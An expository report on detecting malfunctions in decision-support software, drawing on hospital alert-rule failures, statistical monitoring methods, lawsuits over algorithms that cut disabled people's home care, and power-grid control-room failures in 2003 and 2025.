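Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for a hospital's clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had seen at least one malfunction, and 19 saw them at least once a year. Users had reported malfunctions at 24 of the 29 sites, while only six officers had found any by reviewing performance reports, which suggests that hospitals rely on complaints to find them. None of the officers was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users. The survey is weak evidence of how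 common malfunctions are, though, because the officers answered an open invitation on a mailing list, and those who had seen malfunctions may have been more likely to reply.

*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2017) supports this with a larger collection of 68 malfunctions from 14 American sites, gathered through interviews, an online form, firing records and the comments doctors typed when they dismissed alerts. Users had reported 37 of the malfunctions, and reviews of firing data had turned up 17. In 33 cases the rule fired when it should not have, and in 18 it failed to fire when it should have. Since most discoveries began with a complaint, and people seldom complain about an alert they never saw, the true share of failures to fire is probably higher. In one case, a hospital lost its connection to an outside service that advises on scans, and no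 advice appeared for four days. Nobody complained. Staff found out because an automated monitor registered a drop from more than 1,000 alerts a day to none.

The commonest causes were mundane:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| An error in building a well-designed rule | 14 |
| An error in the design itself | 11 |
| A new code or term that the rule did not include | 10 |
| A defect in the record software | 10 |
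| A move between test and live systems | 7 |
| A change in the values a field could take | 6 |
| Other | 10 |

Of the 68 rules, 37 had been wrong since the day they went live, so their past behaviour was no guide to correct behaviour. A rule that never fired, or fired absurdly often, might still have looked suspicious, but comparing rules with their own history could have caught at most the 31 that broke later. In another 14 cases, the rule fired for the right patients but displayed the wrong text or offered the wrong action, which leaves the number of firings unchanged.

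Later papers describe the same kinds of malfunction. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, add nine cases in which rules mishandled how a drug is given, causing false alerts in some and missing alerts in others. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) still lists software releases and changes in clinical recommendations, workflow and hospital policy among the causes of malfunctions.

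### How a monitor reads the counts

The simplest tool is a control chart, which plots a count over time between two limits. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) explains that the chart is meant to separate ordinary variation from variation with a specific cause. Setting the limits requires trading off false alarms against delay, as with the cumulative sum.

For a count of independent events, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the average. If a rule fires 100 times in an average month, the standard deviation is 10, and limits of three standard deviations lie at 70 and 130. A month with 60 alerts would raise a flag. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, combined this test with three others that can pick up smaller or slower changes:

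- two of three consecutive results more than two standard deviations from the average, on the same side
- eight or more consecutive results on the same side of the average
- six or more results that rise or fall steadily

Each extra test also adds false alarms. Eight results in a row fall on the same side of the average by chance once in 128 tries. In a hospital with 226 rules that all work correctly, about two would show such a run in any given month.

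Control charts assume a stable average, but the number of hospital alerts falls every weekend and drifts over the years. *Change-Point Detection Method for Clinical Decision Support System Rule Monitoring*, by Liu, Wright and Hauskrecht, presents a method for such data. It estimates the weekly pattern from the last 140 days and removes it. It then takes the latest 14 days and tries every date on which the average might have changed. For each date it measures how much better two averages fit the data than one, and the largest improvement becomes that day's score. The method also assumes occasional extreme days, so a single odd count has little influence.

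Liu and colleagues tested their method on 22 known changes in 14 rules from a teaching hospital. They measured each method's delay in detecting a change, averaged over every false-alarm rate from 0 to 100%. Their best version averaged 0.32 days, compared with 0.62 for a method that models the counts as Poisson-distributed (the standard assumption for random events), 0.98 for one that assumes a normal distribution, 1.16 for one based on ranks and 1.88 for random guessing. These averages include settings that flag almost every day, which no hospital would tolerate, so the ranking of the methods is more informative than the delays.

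They also inserted artificial changes into healthy data. When a rule's alerts doubled, the best version scored 0.39 and random guessing 2.37. When alerts rose by only a fifth, the scores were 1.72 and 2.01, and the new method was no longer significantly better than its rivals. A two-week window would therefore be almost useless for detecting the amiodarone fault, because even a 40% fall spread over two years is less than 1% every two weeks. The cumulative sum described earlier is better suited to slow losses, but Liu and colleagues point out that it needs a reference value, which is hard to set when the normal level keeps changing.

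A hospital may need more than one method to detect malfunctions because they show up differently in the records. *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions* (2018) evaluated six models on four Brigham alerts with known malfunctions, including the lead, amiodarone and coronary disease rules. Some models look for a date when the level of alerts changed, and others forecast each count from earlier ones and flag large errors. The lead rule stopped firing abruptly, while the amiodarone rule declined gradually, so a model tuned to one pattern could easily miss the other.

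### How much work the flags create

Kassakian and colleagues give the best available figures on what such monitoring yields. At Oregon Health and Science University, a 576-bed hospital with commercial record software, they examined 226 rules over five years, a total of 8,300 alert-months, counting each month that each rule was active. One expert looked at every graph and picked out 21 anomalies for investigation. Four were malfunctions, eight were false alarms with a legitimate explanation, and nine could not be classified.

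Neither analysts nor users had noticed any of the four malfunctions. Alerts about enoxaparin, a blood thinner, fell from between 60 and 100 a month to fewer than 10 after routine maintenance of a drug list replaced the dummy entry that triggered them. A reminder about flu vaccination stayed off for two winters because the analyst who normally switched it on was on leave. A reminder to record patients' height, which doctors need for chemotherapy doses, stopped when its clinic's entry disappeared from the scheduling system. In the fourth case, which remains puzzling, alerts about coronary disease at least doubled after somebody widened the list of drugs that would suppress them, a change that should have reduced their number.

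Between 19% and 62% of the anomalies were real malfunctions, depending on how many of the nine unresolved cases were malfunctions. The researchers had searched edit histories and work logs and questioned analysts, pharmacists and clinical staff. But many of the changes were years old by then, and the software overwrote the earlier version of a rule whenever someone edited it. The researchers expect that investigating an anomaly within days would be much easier.

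Automated control charts reduced the need for visual inspection but produced more rules to investigate. They suited only 154 of the 226 rules, because the rest had no stable period to serve as a baseline. Among those 154, the charts flagged 18 of the 19 anomalies the expert had seen, and 44 rules that had looked normal to the expert. The paper reports a sensitivity of 95% and a precision of 29%, but these figures assume the expert's judgments were correct. Only three of the 62 flagged rules, or about 5%, were confirmed malfunctions. The real figure could be higher, because the team did not have the resources to investigate the 44 rules that only the charts had flagged.

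The workload is manageable when monitoring covers rules. Kassakian and colleagues estimate that a hospital with more than 200 alerts will find one or two malfunctions a year, and 21 investigations in five years is about four a year. A scheme that flags individual recommendations will usually produce far more cases, so reviewers will have less time for each one. Staff also tend to tire of alerts.

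The investigators reached a verdict on only 12 of 21 anomalies (57%). The unresolved cases also matter for holds, because a hold is less useful when reviewers miss faults. An agency can make its own reviews more conclusive by keeping old versions of its rules and a reliable log of edits.

### When the patients change

A system's output can also change sharply with no fault in the software. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) examined the start of the COVID-19 pandemic at hospitals using the Epic Sepsis Model, a statistical model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. From three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case to three weeks after, daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The number of hospital patients fell 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, so the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to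 21%.

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and the patients who remained were sicker on average. If the only change had been that healthier patients stayed away, the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have been a share of 14%. The rest of the rise must have come from additional alerts, either because new patients were at risk of sepsis or because the model mistook COVID-19 for it. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

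A monitor needs to account for the number of patients, as the weekly figures show. One week after the first case, the hospitals had 911 alerts a day, almost the same as the 921 a week earlier, although the number of patients had already dropped by an eighth. A chart of raw counts would have shown nothing unusual. Kassakian and colleagues had assumed that the population behind each rule varied by less than 20%, which is reasonable in ordinary years but was badly wrong in April 2020.

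The University of Michigan paused the alerts that month after nurses reported too many of them. In this report's terms, the hospital made the model abstain entirely and left staff to judge sepsis themselves. The pause may have been sensible even if the alerts were accurate, since Wong and colleagues note that hospitals had built their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections. But it also removed any correct warnings when patients were unusually ill, and nobody can tell from alert counts whether the pause did more good than harm.

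Newer evidence suggests that each hospital needs its own baseline, because an alert rate that indicates a fault in one hospital may be normal in another. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) assessed the second version of the model on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems. The area under the curve, which is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Performance varied widely between institutions, most alerts were false, and the alert burden was high. The study recommends that hospitals test the model on their own patients and find ways to silence surplus alerts.

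### From the whole system to one patient

Counts reveal changes that affect many people, but they are nearly useless for finding one wrong recommendation. Suppose Ruth's programme makes 400 cuts in an average month. The standard deviation is about 20, so a control chart would flag the total only above 460. If a neighbour's assessment were misfiled under Ruth's name and led to a wrong cut, the total would rise only from 400 to 401. Errors can also cancel out. If an update made 50 wrong cuts and wrongly spared 50 other clients, the total would still be 400.

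Detecting a single wrong decision requires information about the patient. In *Conditional Outlier Detection for Clinical Alerting*, Hauskrecht, Valko and colleagues (2010) proposed measuring how unusual a decision is for a patient in a given state. In their example, a patient has received heparin, a blood thinner, for six days and has a low and falling platelet count. This can be a sign of a dangerous reaction to the drug, and doctors would typically order a particular blood test. If nobody has ordered it, the method can flag the omission, which a count of alerts cannot reveal.

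*Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues, 2012) is the fuller of the two papers. Both reappeared on a preprint server in 2026, but they concern 4,486 heart-surgery patients whom a Pittsburgh hospital treated between 2002 and 2006. The software took a snapshot of each patient's record, including test results, drugs and procedures, at eight every morning. It learned from the 2002–2004 cases how likely doctors were to order each test or drug over the next 24 hours. The anomaly score is 1 − P(*y* | *x*), where *x* is the patient's state and *y* is the decision.

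A decision can look odd simply because the record is a few hours behind events. The software therefore calculates the score twice, once from the patient's state before the decision and once from their state the next morning, and keeps the lower score. Suppose 95% of similar patients would receive heparin and this patient did not. The first score is 0.95. If the next morning's results show bleeding, and 70% of patients in that state would go without heparin, the second score is 0.30. The software keeps the 0.30, so an alert is unlikely.

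Fifteen doctors, in groups of three, judged 222 of the resulting alerts, and a majority found 121 of them (55%) useful. The share rose with the score, from 25% in the lowest band to 66% in the highest. Alerts about missing laboratory tests were most often judged useful, at 66%, and alerts about missing drugs least often, at 40%. These rates are probably higher than a hospital would see in daily use, because the researchers chose mostly strong anomalies and the doctors judged old cases without the interruptions of a ward. The doctors also disagreed a good deal, with two members of the same group agreeing on whether an alert was useful between 59% and 80% of the time.

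One useful alert concerned levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone. The patient had taken it before surgery, and the hospital had ordered a week's supply. The patient stayed longer and nobody renewed the order, so the drug stopped abruptly without any doctor deciding to stop it. A false alarm looked very similar on the record. Another patient was not receiving heparin two days after surgery, and the software recommended continuing it. That patient was returning to the operating theatre because of persistent bleeding, and following the advice could have been dangerous. A doctor had recorded the reason only in the progress notes, which the software could not read. Whether a monitor treats a change as unexplained therefore depends on which parts of the record it can use.

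Hauskrecht and colleagues checked doctors' decisions, but the same calculation could check a decision aid, with the aid's recommendation as *y*. If an update began to cut clients with Ruth's needs to 10 hours, the monitor could flag Ruth's case on the first day, because such clients had almost never received 10 hours before. To catch a neighbour's assessment in Ruth's file, the monitor would also have to estimate how often someone with Ruth's condition recovers so much in three months.

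## Court cases over algorithms that suddenly cut care

Ruth's cut from 40 hours to 10 is invented, but disabled people in Arkansas and Idaho have lost home care in much the same way. Their lawsuits showed how the software worked and who could overrule it. A third case, against the insurer UnitedHealth, is still in progress. Each case raises the questions of whether a comparison with the person's earlier allocation would have caught the cut, whether a flag would have been enough, and who had the power to stop it.

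### Arkansas

Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, joined an Arkansas home-care programme in 2008, when assessors interviewed clients and decided how often a carer should visit (Lecher, 2018, *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*). Nurses commonly awarded up to 56 hours a week, according to the legal research site midpage's summary of a 2017 Arkansas Supreme Court opinion. In January 2016 the state replaced the nurses' discretion with an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs), which sorts clients into tiers, each with a fixed number of hours.

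Almost half of the clients then lost hours, according to the Eighth Circuit's 2022 ruling in a later case, *Elder v. Gillespie*. Seven clients sued in state court, alleging an average cut of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. A 43% cut from the 56-hour level leaves about 32 hours. Midpage lists harms including going without food, staying in soiled clothing and a higher risk of falls. Dobbs had nobody to help her use the toilet, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

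Some of the cuts were also mistakes by the state's own standards. According to The Markup (2020), advocates discovered during the litigation that the software vendor had not properly accounted for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which reduced care hours for hundreds of people.

The courts intervened mainly on procedure. In July 2016, a federal judge ordered the state not to reduce the benefits of one client, Ethel Jacobs, until her case was over, but declined to stop the use of the assessment tool. That November, Jacobs won her claim that the state had given inadequate notice but lost her claim that the programme lacked ascertainable standards. The judge required future notices to explain in plain terms why benefits were falling, referring to the method and the person's health.

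A state judge protected the seven plaintiffs in February 2017 and barred the algorithm for everyone in May 2018, because the Arkansas Department of Human Services had not properly told the public about the new method before adopting it. *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, 2018) reports that legislators approved an emergency rule the same week. The judge held the department in contempt (Davis, *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*), but the state's Supreme Court later overturned that finding. None of these rulings depended on whether the algorithm gave people the right number of hours.

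Comparing each client's new hours with the old ones would have revealed the cuts, since a fall from 56 hours to 32 is far larger than ordinary variation between assessments. But a flag on the nurse's screen would have achieved little, because the nurse could no longer change the hours. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* reports that a federal Medicaid official told the state it could not let nurses use discretion in allocating hours. The department's leaders, its federal overseers and the judges could have stopped the cuts, but they needed to know before the launch how many clients would lose hours and how many hours each would lose.

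With that count, the department could also have softened the change. IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, a University of Michigan extract from Lecher's article, includes advice from Brant Fries, who developed the algorithm, to let existing clients keep their hours or to adjust them gradually. Either would have given the lawyers time to find the coding errors before clients lost most of the care at stake.

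### Idaho

Idaho's software sets a yearly budget for adults with developmental disabilities who live at home or in the community. *Memorandum Decision and Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2016) describes the calculation. An assessor visits, fills in a form of about six pages and enters the answers. The software starts from a fixed sum, called the constant, and adds or subtracts an amount for each answer. For one plaintiff, K.C., the constant was $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, then made further adjustments.

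Before July 2011, the constant in the state's budget formula was $54,965.65, according to the Ninth Circuit's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015). The state's health department lowered the constant by about 55% when it added living situation to the formula. It also changed the weights of other answers and stopped counting the need for help with mobility. Many budgets fell that autumn.

The data behind the new formula were poor. The department began with 3,512 records and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Of the rest, 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in its systems, and one record showed a budget of $24 million. The statistical software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the original set. The department argued that this was a statistically significant sample. The judge replied that so many known errors suggested there were unknown ones too, and noted that one region was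 substantially underrepresented. The department knew that the tool needed recalibrating every year but had not done it, and had never checked how many people received too little. A manager testified that lawyers had advised the department to stop testing during the case.

The notices that participants received in 2011 gave the new budget but no reason for the change. In 2012 the department proposed a longer version, with the full calculation and the assessor's form attached, but the district court rejected it too. A participant could see every number behind the new budget and still not know why it was lower than last year's. The third version had boxes for the assessor to tick, including one to show that the assessor had "observed or verified" a change. The judge rejected it in 2016 because an assessor who relied on somebody else's comments could tick the box without explaining anything.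 He suggested separating "observed" from "verified" and requiring an explanation whenever the assessor had only verified the change.

Comparison with the previous budget would have caught these cuts as well, and the Ninth Circuit in effect used that comparison to decide whether a person had lost a legal right. It held that a person whose new budget is lower has lost the right to plan services worth as much as the current ones. It rejected the department's argument that nobody could expect a budget to last beyond its year, because the rules required a new evaluation annually. The state may still reduce a budget, but it must give the person reasons and a chance to contest them. The comparison misses people whose budgets were too low from the start, and the department itself estimated that the tool gave up to 15% of participants an inadequate budget.

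A flag that showed only the size of the drop would have failed for the same reason as the notices. Even a good explanation would have helped only if it reached someone with the authority to change the budget, and few people had that authority. Care managers had to keep plans within the budget. Hearing officers could uphold a decision or send it back, but could not change the figure. Two programme managers could raise a budget if "health and safety" required it, but nobody had defined the phrase. The department had abolished an earlier human review, which raised 62% of the budgets that went through it.

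The judges therefore put the cuts on hold themselves. From 2012 an injunction kept the first plaintiffs at their earlier level of services, and in 2014 the court extended it to the whole programme. In *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*, the ACLU of Idaho, which represented the plaintiffs, puts the restored assistance at about $30 million a year. In 2016 the district court went further than the Arkansas courts and ruled that the tool's unreliability itself violated due process. It did not ban the tool, but gave the department 90 days to plan how to improve and regularly test it, define "health and safety", allow challenges to the assessment booklet, and find each participant a suitable representative before confirming a cut.

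### Software errors and intended cuts

The Arkansas department meant to replace nurses' judgment with fixed tiers, and federal officials had approved the programme on the understanding that it would use an objective tool. Many clients lost hours because the algorithm worked as designed, but the miscounting of cerebral palsy was a mistake. In Idaho, too, one person's cut could come from both a deliberate choice, the lower constant, and a fault, the unusable records.

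A comparison with past allocations can't separate deliberate cuts from errors. Suppose a new formula reduces care for 4,000 people by design and for another 300 because of a coding error. The comparison would flag all 4,300 cuts as unexplained departures, and a reviewer who opened one at random would have about a 1 in 14 chance of seeing a cut caused by the error.

Staff can find the errors by applying the written rules by hand to a sample of cases that includes several people with each major diagnosis. If the rules place a client with cerebral palsy in a higher tier than the software does, the software is wrong. If the two agree, the cut comes from the policy, and the argument should be about whether the policy is fair or lawful. Running the old and new methods on the same assessments before launch shows how many people the policy will hurt. An agency needs both checks, because a policy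 can harm people even when the software applies it correctly.

### The Medicaid hold, day by day

Medicaid's federal rules already combine a flag with a hold. Under the eCFR's *Fair Hearings for Applicants and Beneficiaries*, the agency must normally send a notice with specific reasons at least 10 days before reducing services (section 431.211). If the beneficiary requests a hearing before the reduction takes effect, services generally continue until the decision (section 431.230).

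Suppose Ruth's agency sends her notice on 2 March that it will cut her care from 40 hours to 10 on 12 March. How much care she gets while she waits depends on when she asks for a hearing.

| Date of Ruth's request | Her weekly hours before the decision |
|---|---|
| By 11 March | 40, because the agency must continue her services |
| 12 to 22 March | 10, unless the agency chooses to restore the 40 |
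| 23 March to 31 May | 10, though she can still have a hearing if her state allows the full 90 days |
| After 31 May | 10, with no right to a hearing on this notice |

If the letter takes five days to arrive, Ruth has only four full days to ask for a hearing in time to keep her 40 hours, although she may have almost three months to ask for one at all. Asking early is also financially risky. If the hearing upholds the cut on 4 June, she will have received 12 weeks of extra care, or 360 hours. At an invented price of $25 an hour, the agency could try to recover $9,000 from her.

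If the agency cuts her hours without the required advance notice, a different rule requires it to restore them, provided she asks within 10 days of receiving the notice and the cut did not result from applying law or policy. The last condition, like the similar exception to the ordinary hold, is hard to apply to algorithms because a coding error can look like policy to anyone who sees only the formula's result. In Arkansas, it took a lawsuit to find the errors. An agency that called every output of its software "policy" could end the hold for the people whose hours the software had cut in error.

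The hold can also fail. In 2019 Arkansas moved to another assessment tool, and three clients who had each received 30 to 33 hours a week lost some or all of their care. They appealed and asked for their services to continue, but the department cut the services anyway. Two clients went without services for about three months and the third, Ginger Elder, for about two. The department conceded this to the Eighth Circuit and called it a mistake. It restored the benefits only after the clients sued or a lawyer contacted it. The plaintiffs also alleged that the department's computers automatically cut benefits by the tenth day after a notice, and that at least 30 other people had lost services despite appealing in time. The court did not test those allegations because it was deciding only whether the case could go ahead.

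Elder's history made her cut especially conspicuous. According to her complaint, as summarised in a ruling published by Justia, the department had increased her hours in 2016, 2017 and 2018, to about 30 a week, before ending them altogether. In June 2020 it gave her about 30 hours again and withdrew the 2019 decision, according to *Elder v. Putnam* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, 2021). The cut would have been easy to flag, but her request for a hearing was already a stronger warning than any flag, and it did not stop the cut. If software carries out reductions on a set date, that same software has to block a reduction while an appeal is pending.

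### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth is accused of misusing it in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. The plaintiffs, who include the estates of patients who have died, allege that the company used artificial intelligence in place of medical professionals and overrode the patients' doctors, as Arnall Golden Gregory's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit* recounts. UnitedHealth contests the claims, and the rulings so far do not decide whether they are true.

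Those rulings concern which claims can proceed and what evidence the company must produce. The judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed claims that UnitedHealth broke the terms of its own coverage documents, according to midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. Chipman and Graham (2026), in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, explain that the plaintiffs rely on wording that promised clinicians would make the decisions. The plaintiffs could therefore win without proving that the tool's predictions were inaccurate.

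In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to disclose internal records on whether the tool was designed to override doctors' judgment, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. On 1 September it allowed the company to amend its defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). UnitedHealth Group filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) three days later. The parties were then still preparing to argue whether the plaintiffs may sue on behalf of everyone affected.

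Comparing nH Predict's advice with its own past advice might reveal nothing here. Suppose the tool predicts on a patient's first day in a nursing home that she will need 17 days, and the insurer stops paying on day 17. Her care ends abruptly, but the prediction never changed. A more useful check would compare the prediction with the treating doctor's recommendation and flag a large gap. Whether the flag would be enough depends on whether the clinician who reads it is free to disagree with the tool. The central dispute is whether UnitedHealth's clinicians, who officially had the power to approve more care, also had it in practice. The records that the court ordered the company to disclose may help settle it.

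### What lawsuits leave out

Lawsuits are good at exposing how a cut happened. They forced disclosure of Idaho's 733 usable records and Arkansas's coding errors, which no client could have found from a notice. They also document harm in detail and show whether an agency can explain its decision to a judge.

Court cases can't show how often algorithms cut care wrongly, because courts see only the cuts that somebody contests. Contesting a cut is hard. Almost 39% of Idaho's participants had no legal guardian or conservator in 2015, and a service coordinator testified that none of her clients could manage an appeal without help. If such people don't appeal, that is poor evidence that their budgets were right. But people whose reductions were sound have less reason to sue, and hardly anyone sues over receiving too much, so contested cases may also make a tool look worse than it is.

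The percentages in the court records need the same caution. In Idaho, 62% of the budgets that went to human review rose, but the people who asked for review may largely have been those with strong grounds. Arkansas's "almost half" covers everyone in the programme, but it counts all reductions, whether right or wrong. Idaho's estimate of up to 15% is the closest to an error rate, but the department never checked it.

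Winning an appeal doesn't improve these figures. Tech Policy Press' *Automation and the Fight for Care* points out that the algorithm also stays the same after an individual wins, so the next person has to appeal against the same problem. To learn how common wrongful cuts are, an agency would have to review a random sample of all its reductions, including those nobody challenged.

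## Failures of decision support in power-grid control rooms

A grid operator may have less than half an hour to decide whether to disconnect part of a city, while the clients in Arkansas and Idaho had days or weeks to contest a cut. The operator depends on software to know whether the disconnection is necessary. In August 2003, control-room tools in Ohio failed without the operators noticing, and nobody cut power locally, which could have prevented a blackout across an area of 50 million people. In May 2025, the organisation that oversees Louisiana's grid ordered a sudden power cut around New Orleans, a little over three hours after telling the local utility that none would be needed.

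The tools in both cases relied on physical models of the grid and fixed limits. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a machine-learning model abruptly advising operators to cut customers' power, so these cases are only analogies.

### What the tools do

Sensors at power plants and substations send readings to the control room, often every few seconds. A state estimator is a program that combines these readings with a model of the network to estimate the voltage at each point and the flow on each line. If the model treats a line as in service when it is out, the measured flows will not fit the model. The program then either finds no solution or marks its solution as unreliable.

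Contingency analysis starts from that estimate and calculates what would happen if one more line or power plant failed. Suppose three identical lines supply a city with 1,200 megawatts (MW), or 400 each, and each can safely carry 550. No line is overloaded, but if one failed, the other two would have to carry 600 each and might soon fail as well. Operators try to keep the grid able to survive any single failure, which engineers call N-1 security.

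The alarm processor checks incoming readings and alerts operators when a switch opens or a value passes its limit. Operators rely on it because nobody can watch thousands of readings at once.

Load shedding means deliberately disconnecting some customers to save the wider system. In the three-line city, cutting demand by 100 MW would lower the flow on each remaining line after a failure to 550 MW. The operator may have to make that cut while all three lines are still working, to guard against a failure that may never happen, and the customers who lose power can't tell whether the cut was necessary or a mistake.

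### Ohio, August 2003

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs the afternoon from phone transcripts, computer records and simulations. FirstEnergy was the utility in northern Ohio, and its reliability coordinator, MISO (then called the Midwest Independent System Operator), was responsible for the security of the grid across a wider region.

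| Time | Event | What staff did or knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's state estimator gives an unreliable result because its model includes a line that is out of service | An analyst corrects the model by 13:00, but forgets to turn the automatic runs back on |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm processor stalls | The operators do not realise it |
| 14:41–14:54 | The server that runs the alarms fails, followed by its backup | Automatic pages go to computer staff, who do not tell the operators |
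| 15:05 | A major line touches a tree and shuts off | Neither FirstEnergy nor MISO realises it |
| 15:32 | Another major line touches a tree and shuts off | MISO sees an overload and phones FirstEnergy at 15:36 |
| 15:41 | One more major line is lost to a tree | A minute later, an operator tells computer staff that the screens are not updating |
| 16:06 | The Sammis-Star line shuts off under heavy load, and failures spread out of control | MISO's tools had returned to full automatic operation about two minutes earlier |

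MISO's state estimator did give a warning by marking its 12:15 result as a poor fit. At about 14:40, staff discovered that the automatic runs were off and turned them back on, but the program found no solution because its model still included another line, in a neighbouring coordinator's area, that had shut off at 14:02. An engineer suspected that line, but a MISO operator mistakenly said it was in service, and MISO didn't phone the neighbour to check until about 15:30. The software had in effect given no answer, and MISO carried on for most of the afternoon without the analysis that would have shown how vulnerable Ohio had become.

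FirstEnergy's alarm processor gave no warning when it got stuck on a single event and new data piled up behind it. When the server failed, the system moved the alarm program, still stuck, to the backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Some paper charts kept scrolling, but the pens drew a straight line at the last valid reading. Computer staff restarted the main server at 15:08, and their checks showed every program running, but the alarm program was still frozen. The staff did not ask the operators whether alarms were coming through.

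FirstEnergy had no program to report that the alarm system itself had failed, although its staff knew such failures happened. One employee told investigators that it was not unusual for alarms to update slowly or stop completely.

### How operators read the silence

At 14:32 AEP, a neighbouring utility, phoned FirstEnergy about a line they shared, which had shut off and come back on five minutes earlier. FirstEnergy's operators had seen nothing. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from its own equipment, and FirstEnergy replied that it had no alarms and saw no problem. AEP's staff then dismissed their own correct record as a fluke. Power-plant operators phoned to report voltage spikes, but as late as 15:56 FirstEnergy's staff still thought the trouble was elsewhere, and one said that "AEP must have lost some major stuff".

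The operators took the lack of alarms as evidence that the grid was healthy, but it was also evidence that the alarm system had failed. Suppose, with invented figures, that an alarm system is down for 1 hour in 500, and that a working one stays silent for an hour only 1 time in 200. In 100,000 hours, the system would be down and silent for 200 hours, and working but silent for 499. A silent hour therefore raises the chance that the system is down from 0.2% to 29% (200 in 699). That would easily justify sending a test alarm, even before anyone phoned to report a fault.

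The missing alarms mattered because the grid was still recoverable. According to the Task Force, the grid met reliability limits until the first major line failed at 15:05. After that, one more failure could overload another line, and FirstEnergy had 30 minutes under the rules to restore a safe margin. The next line failed after 26 minutes, before anyone at FirstEnergy knew the 30-minute period had begun.

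The investigators calculated that cutting 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line failed could have prevented the blackout, but they warned that by 15:46 it may have been too late. FirstEnergy had no automatic load shedding and did not attempt a manual cut. The blackout took down 61,800 MW of load.

If a decision aid with accurate data had recommended that cut at 15:40, the recommendation would have been an extreme departure, and the operators would have had good reason to suspect a fault. Their screens showed no alarms or lost lines, and nothing on record would have explained the advice, because the record had stopped updating. A monitor that compares advice with recorded changes in the facts therefore needs to check how old the record is. The flag "no recorded change since 14:14" would give an operator much more information than "no recorded change".

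At 15:35 that afternoon, AEP asked PJM, the neighbouring reliability coordinator, to arrange 350 MW of relief for an overloaded line by reducing scheduled power transfers. The size of the request reflected a real emergency, but most such requests were for 25 to 50 MW, so staff were suspicious and tried to find out why AEP needed so much. The line shut off six minutes later, while they were still discussing it. The delay probably did no harm, since the investigators found that the relief would hardly have reduced the overload, and such measures usually take 30 to 60 minutes to work.

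Better alarms alone might not have prevented the 2003 blackout. FirstEnergy's computers kept sending accurate data to its neighbours, and MISO received the signals from the line that failed at 15:05. MISO's software displayed them as changes in individual circuit breakers instead of as a lost line, and staff did not work out what had happened until that evening. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, which writes North America's grid reliability standards, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation and attributes the blackout to decisions by people and organisations. Those included letting trees grow into the lines and, as the Task Force found, giving operators little emergency training.

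### Monitoring the monitor

NERC's later standards address several of these failures. TOP-010-1(i), which applies to transmission operators such as FirstEnergy, requires procedures for assessing the quality of real-time data and the analysis based on it, and for showing that quality to operators. A state estimate from 13:00 should not look current at 14:30. The standard also requires a monitor for the alarm processor, as does IRO-018-1(i), the parallel standard for reliability coordinators. Under IRO-018-1(i), the monitor must notify system operators when the alarm processor fails. In 2003, the automatic pages about the failed servers went to computer staff, who did not tell the operators.

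The monitor also has to test whether the alarm program is producing alarms. FirstEnergy's checks at 15:08 confirmed only that the program was running. A better test sends an artificial event through the alarm processor every minute and alerts the operators if no alarm comes out. The monitor should run on separate equipment, because a fault that moves to the backup along with the software, as it did in Ohio, could disable the monitor too.

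The same test would also work for the hospital rules that stopped firing for years. A fictitious patient who had taken amiodarone for a year, entered every night under the current drug code, would have exposed the missing thyroid reminder within a day. But the test detects only missing output, so it doesn't help when two working tools disagree, as they did in Louisiana.

### New Orleans, 25 May 2025

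MISO, now the Midcontinent Independent System Operator, also coordinates the grid in Louisiana, where Entergy's companies supply New Orleans and much of the surrounding area. Southeast Louisiana can import only a limited amount of power, and on May 25, 2025, one of the four major lines into the area was still out after a tornado in March. MISO's *May 25 Transmission Load Shed Event* (2025), a presentation to the state's utility regulator, lists four generating units on planned outage (2,654 MW in total) and eight on unplanned outage (3,867 MW).

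Entergy had proposed switching some lines to redirect the flow, and MISO had agreed. Entergy's *May 2025 Load Shed After Action Report* (2025) quotes MISO as saying on a 12:56 pm call that with this plan "we don't even have to shed load". At 3:59 pm MISO declared a transmission emergency but requested no action. Five minutes later it asked Entergy to study the plan again. At 4:20 pm it ordered Entergy to "shed 500 MWs of load in the Slidell and New Orleans areas".

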